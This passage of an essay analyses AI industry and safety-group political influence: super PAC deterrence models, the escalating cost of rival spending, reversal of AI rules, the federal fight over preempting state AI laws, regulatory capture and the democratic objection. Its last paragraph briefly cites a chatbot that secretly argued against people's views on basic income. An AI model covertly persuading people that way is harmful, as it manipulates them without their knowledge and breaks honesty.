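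Whether the threat works depends on how likely a legislator thinks she is to be targeted. Suppose an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. If she thinks sponsoring a bill brings a 50% chance of an attack, sponsoring it lowers her chance of re-election by ten points, and she will probably drop it. If she thinks the chance of an attack is 5%, the loss is only one point, and she may gain more than that from voters who want regulation.

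Leading the Future's record suggests that 5% would be too high. Bores was the only congressional candidate it spent money to oppose, and it attacked no one else after he lost, although it had tens of millions of dollars left. Lasher kept campaigning on AI safety while the network spent millions against Bores in the same race. If the spending didn't deter a politician that close to it, it may not have deterred others. But Lasher knew the network was focused on his opponent, so he had less to fear than the next sponsor of an AI bill would.

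The threat of election spending probably deterred politicians more before the elections than it does now. Fairshake's defeat in Ohio showed that a politician can win despite the largest campaign the crypto industry has ever funded against a candidate. That threat may become more effective again if the industry targets a weaker candidate next time.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

A network could test whether its ads changed votes by running them in a random half of a set of similar areas and comparing how the two halves voted. The networks could afford this, but they have little reason to publish a disappointing result. Researchers could make a rougher estimate by comparing each candidate with others from the same party in similar seats, as with South Carolina and Kansas.

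Backlash is easier to test. Researchers could show voters the same ad, tell a random half of them that AI investors paid for it, and compare how much the two groups like the candidate. This would show whether learning who paid hurts the candidate, but not how many voters had heard about the donors.

Legislators who are about to retire are the most useful people to study for deterrence, because a super PAC can't threaten their re-election. If fear of an attack matters, legislators who plan to run again should have become less willing to sponsor AI bills after June 2026, compared with those who are leaving. Drafts and emails could help show whether a legislator weakened a bill instead of dropping it, as some may do. The first vote in the new Congress on overriding state AI laws will be another test. Researchers should compare the winners Leading the Future supported with similar members it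 didn't support, and account for what each had said about AI before receiving any help. Otherwise, they could mistake the network's choice of sympathetic candidates for an effect of its money.

### How rival spending raises the price

Public First was formed in response to Leading the Future. Its organisers told Axios that their fundraising surge in June reflected a backlash against Leading the Future's spending.

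A simple model shows what this does to the cost of influence. Two candidates have equal support and $10 million each. Network A supports one of them and network B supports the other. The chance that A's candidate wins is that candidate's share of all the money, so

**chance = (10 + A) ÷ (20 + A + B)**

where A and B are what the two networks spend, in millions of dollars.

| A spends | B spends | Chance that A's candidate wins |
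|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 50% |
| $5 million | $0 | 60% |
| $5 million | $5 million | 50% |
| $12.5 million | $5 million | 60% |
| $12.5 million | $12.5 million | 50% |

With no opposition, network A pays $5 million for a ten-point advantage, or $500,000 per point. Once network B has spent $5 million, the same advantage costs A $12.5 million in total, or $1.25 million per point. B can then cancel that advantage by raising its own total to $12.5 million, which returns the race to where it started after the two networks have spent $25 million.

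The marginal cost also rises as the two networks spend more. An additional $1 million raises the chance by about 2.4 percentage points if neither network has spent anything, but by only about 1.6 points if each has already spent $5 million. The model's estimate of the effect of money is probably too high, especially for a general election, but the marginal cost would rise in the same way if each dollar did much less.

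Neither side can safely stop spending on its own. If B had spent nothing in this example, A's candidate would have kept the ten-point advantage. Both would be better off if they agreed to stop, but they have little reason to trust each other, and donors could easily break the agreement by giving anonymously through nonprofits.

Matching the other side's spending can still be worthwhile if it protects legislators from threats. If a sponsor of an AI bill expects Public First to defend her, an attack might cut her chance of re-election by five percentage points instead of 20, and she has much less reason to drop the bill. This can work even if she doesn't know exactly how much money Public First has. For several months, politicians could reasonably have believed that Anthropic's first $20 million was available to defend them. That may have reassured some of them, even though Public First Action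 was never allowed to use the money that way.

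## Whether the changes last, and when influence backfires

After a campaign wins a vote, the next legislature, president or chief executive may reverse the result. The Congress elected in November 2026 could override state AI laws that took years to pass, and a later Congress could repeal any federal rules that replace them. In the basic ratio, duration is part of S, the value at stake, because a good decision that is reversed after a year is worth much less than one that lasts a decade.

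### What a yearly chance of reversal costs

Suppose a new rule does v worth of good in each year it is in force, and at the end of each year there is a chance r that somebody reverses it. Its expected value is

**v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r**

On average, the rule lasts 1 ÷ r years. If winning the rule cost C and upkeep costs u a year, then

**value per unit of cost = (v ÷ r) ÷ (C + u ÷ r)**

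The table applies this to a rule worth $1 million a year that cost $1 million to win and costs $100,000 a year to maintain.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Average life | Total benefit | Total cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | $2 million | $1.2 million | $1.67 |
| 30% | 3.3 years | $3.3 million | $1.33 million | $2.50 |
| 10% | 10 years | $10 million | $2 million | $5.00 |
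| 2% | 50 years | $50 million | $6 million | $8.33 |

The rule in the last row lasts 25 times as long as the one in the first, but because of upkeep it delivers only five times the benefit per dollar. Upkeep can still be an excellent investment. If spending $100,000 a year keeps the annual chance of reversal at 10% instead of 30%, it adds $6.7 million of benefit for about $1 million in total.

How long a change lasts matters less to people who expect AI to change the world soon. If a rule will be irrelevant after five years, a 2% chance of reversal makes it worth $4.8 million and a 30% chance makes it worth $2.8 million, a much smaller gap than in the table. Even a rule that lasts two years may be enough if companies hand AI research over to AI systems during that time.

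### Orders, promises and statutes

The chance that a change is reversed rises sharply when somebody new takes over. The table shows what happened to seven changes that people concerned about AI had wanted.

| Change | Form | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, 2018 | Company policy | Google dropped it in February 2025 |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | Federal statute | It survived two changes of president |
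| President Biden's order on AI, October 2023 | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Unit within an agency | The Commerce Department renamed and redirected it in June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Unit within a ministry | A new government kept it and renamed it in February 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act, May 2024 | State statute | The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
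| EU AI Act, August 2024 | EU regulation | It survived a new Commission, but the EU postponed its main high-risk duties |

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Because the order didn't go through Congress, Trump could revoke it on his own, and he did so on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. This risk was clear before the election, since the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order.

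The Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and on protecting American companies from foreign regulation. The administration has since changed the name again. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the centre, so its technical expertise lasted better than its original purpose. In June, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would have written existing federal AI programmes into statute. That would make it harder for a president to redirect them.

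No law protected Britain's institute either. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, probably because both parties wanted Britain to be good at testing AI. So support from the other party can protect a change as effectively as a law.

A company's promise lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. Google made its promise after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and it lasted more than six years, far longer than Biden's order, but Google could drop it without anyone else's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Both changes weakened the promises under competition, when they are most useful. A board seat is no more secure,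 since the one at OpenAI that came with Open Philanthropy's grant was gone within seven years.

Laws tend to last longer, partly because people stop paying attention to them. Of the measures that voters in US states have narrowly approved since 1900, an estimated 80% or so were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those narrowly rejected, many of which passed at a later attempt. Winning a close vote therefore raised a measure's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points. But measures likely to attract more interest after the vote were somewhat less likely to last, and interest in AI is growing quickly. An AI law can also fail before anyone has to comply with it, as Colorado's did.

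### The fight over state AI laws

States have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States, and a single federal law could override them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, tied the ban to federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to shorten it to five years. Blackburn, whose state has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

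The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail. By November, Trump was demanding "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state ones (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). House Republicans tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That failed too, and on 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were "still looking at other places" (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

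Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could not cancel any state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains.

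Colorado was the only state whose AI law the order singled out. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against that law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists the company's objections, including that the law violated free speech, was too vague and interfered with trade between states. Three weeks later, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

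The lawsuit may have contributed, but Polis had already expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators had since postponed it. Colorado still plans to regulate AI. In August, its attorney general proposed rules to implement the new version of the law, according to the law firm Proskauer. xAI has had less success in its lawsuit against a separate California law on disclosing training data. A judge refused to block that law, and the company appealed.

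The administration also tried persuasion and regulation. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to do this.

### A ceiling or a floor

Congress could settle the matter, and its members have increasingly argued about what would replace the state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan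 AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

A federal ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, while a floor lets them. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which mostly sets a ceiling. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

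The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, was stronger on several points than the state laws it would displace. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas the bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The bill would also require annual audits of large developers, which SB 53 does not. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The state campaigns would have got much of what they wanted, but states would have lost the power to pass stricter rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

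By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for the federal law to be a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. This leaves open who decides which law is more protective if, for example, a state requires fewer audits than Congress but imposes much heavier fines.

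As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and no court has ruled against one as a result of the executive order. Trump can veto any bill that sets only minimum standards, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Unless the two sides compromise, the state laws will probably stay in force for now.

Winning in more states doesn't spread the risk of a federal override, because one act of Congress can override all of their laws. A state campaign can even add to the risk. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a new law worth 10 units by 20 percentage points, for a gain of 2 units. If it also annoys enough companies to raise the chance of a federal override by two percentage points, and existing state laws are worth 50 units, it loses 1 unit, or half the gain. But Congress might never have considered the FRONTIER Act if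 states hadn't acted first.

### How influence becomes capture

Influence can also do harm when it succeeds. The risk term in the Effective Institutions Project's model accounts for this, and researchers have studied one form of it, regulatory capture, for decades. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as occurring only if a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes bad laws that officials wrote without industry's help and good laws that companies lobbied for.

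In January and February 2024, the lead researcher held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The table shows the mechanisms the experts mentioned most often, along with one that depends on cultural ties.

| Mechanism | Interviews | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would let China win | Bring in other groups before anyone drafts a bill |
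| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners | Disclosure, and stronger civil society groups |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers who need a company's computing power | Money and computing power from other sources |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data | Reporting rules that let regulators check |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to a famous chief executive | None yet |

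Agenda-setting is harder to spot than a donation. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Officials may then spend a year working out how to measure a risk without asking whether anyone should be taking it. Personal ties can also be hard to spot. An official may trust a friend's view of AI without noticing that the friend works for an AI company.

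The counts reflect what these experts had noticed, which may differ from what works best. The interviewer showed them a list of mechanisms, and nobody currently working at a company that develops general-purpose AI took part. Some results are also out of date. Experts identified donations as important in only four interviews, but AI super PACs have since spent heavily on the midterms.

Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. They also doubted that making lobbyists disclose their meetings would be enough. Limits on officials taking industry jobs could help, but might also deprive governments of people who understand the technology. Wei and colleagues therefore emphasize building expertise in government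 more, so that officials don't have to rely on companies for it.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Accusing a company of regulatory capture is also a political tactic, and David Sacks has used it against Anthropic several times. In October 2026, he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Sacks said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks also called Dario Amodei's plan for a law, published at the end of November, "regulatory capture".

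Sacks had a reasonable point about the October bill. Reaching its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and typical efficiency, and many startups could raise that much. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher and reserves its strictest duties for companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

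The charge is weaker against the November plan, because Amodei was asking for a much longer waiting period than Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, so the rule would slow Anthropic down too. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues also thought it made little sense to worry about barriers to entry when a training run already costs billions of dollars. But a rule that slows every company down can still help the one that is ahead, because it makes overtaking harder. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic already lets in outside evaluators, so that part of the plan would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for a company that doesn't.

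The charge of regulatory capture is premature by Wei and colleagues' definition, because Amodei's plan isn't law and nobody has shown that it would harm the public. Sacks also has an interest here, as a venture capitalist in an industry that would benefit from lighter rules. It would also be capture if companies persuaded the government to drop a rule the public needed.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather let people sue over harm than have officials approve models in advance. Like insurance, such lawsuits would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

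In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a different objection to Amodei's earlier essay. He wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think AI companies should police themselves, least of all when Anthropic is winning the race. Congress can address this objection by treating Amodei's plan as one proposal among many and asking people with no stake in Anthropic to rewrite it.

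### The democratic objection

The question of who gets to decide also applies to donors and campaigners. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes the project's aim as influencing technology companies, governments and international bodies so that AI benefits everyone. The project helped run a workshop for funders who planned to give out hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. The public didn't elect these funders and can't vote them out. The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power and deserves scrutiny, even when donors mean well.

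Targeting makes the problem worse in one respect, because a group looking for good value will be drawn to standards committees and procurement offices, where few people are watching. Private funders can also pay for people who work inside government. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded fellowships that place technology experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. The offices decide whether to take the fellows, and they direct the fellows' work, but the funder still affects which experts are available.

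The usual defence of open persuasion is that it leaves the decision with the official. A legislator who gets a briefing can check it, ask opponents what it left out, or ignore it. Paying for her vote, or hiding a fact that would change it, takes part of the decision away from her and her voters. Policy also wouldn't become more democratic if safety groups stopped briefing officials, because companies would continue. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

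This is a good defence of persuasion, but access is still unequal. Kalla and Broockman's experiment showed that known donors get meetings more easily than ordinary constituents do. Even if donors speak honestly in those meetings, many other people never get one.

In the United States, Congress and the courts allow most attempts to influence officials that stop short of outright bribery. It is a crime to give an official something valuable in exchange for an official act, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that arranging a meeting is not, by itself, an official act. In 2010, it ruled that the government can't limit independent spending on elections, which helped make super PACs possible. Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, but leaving an awkward fact out of a private briefing usually isn't. The House and Senate ethics committees enforce limits on gifts. One expert whom Wei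 and colleagues interviewed had attended dinners that stretched such limits as far as possible.

A reasonable test for anyone who wants a stricter standard than the law is whether the effort would still work if the official and the public knew who was paying for it and why. ControlAI's briefings pass because the group asks politicians to sign a public statement about the risk it is worried about. The chatbot that secretly argued against people's views on basic income would fail, as would many of the super PAC ads that never mentioned AI.
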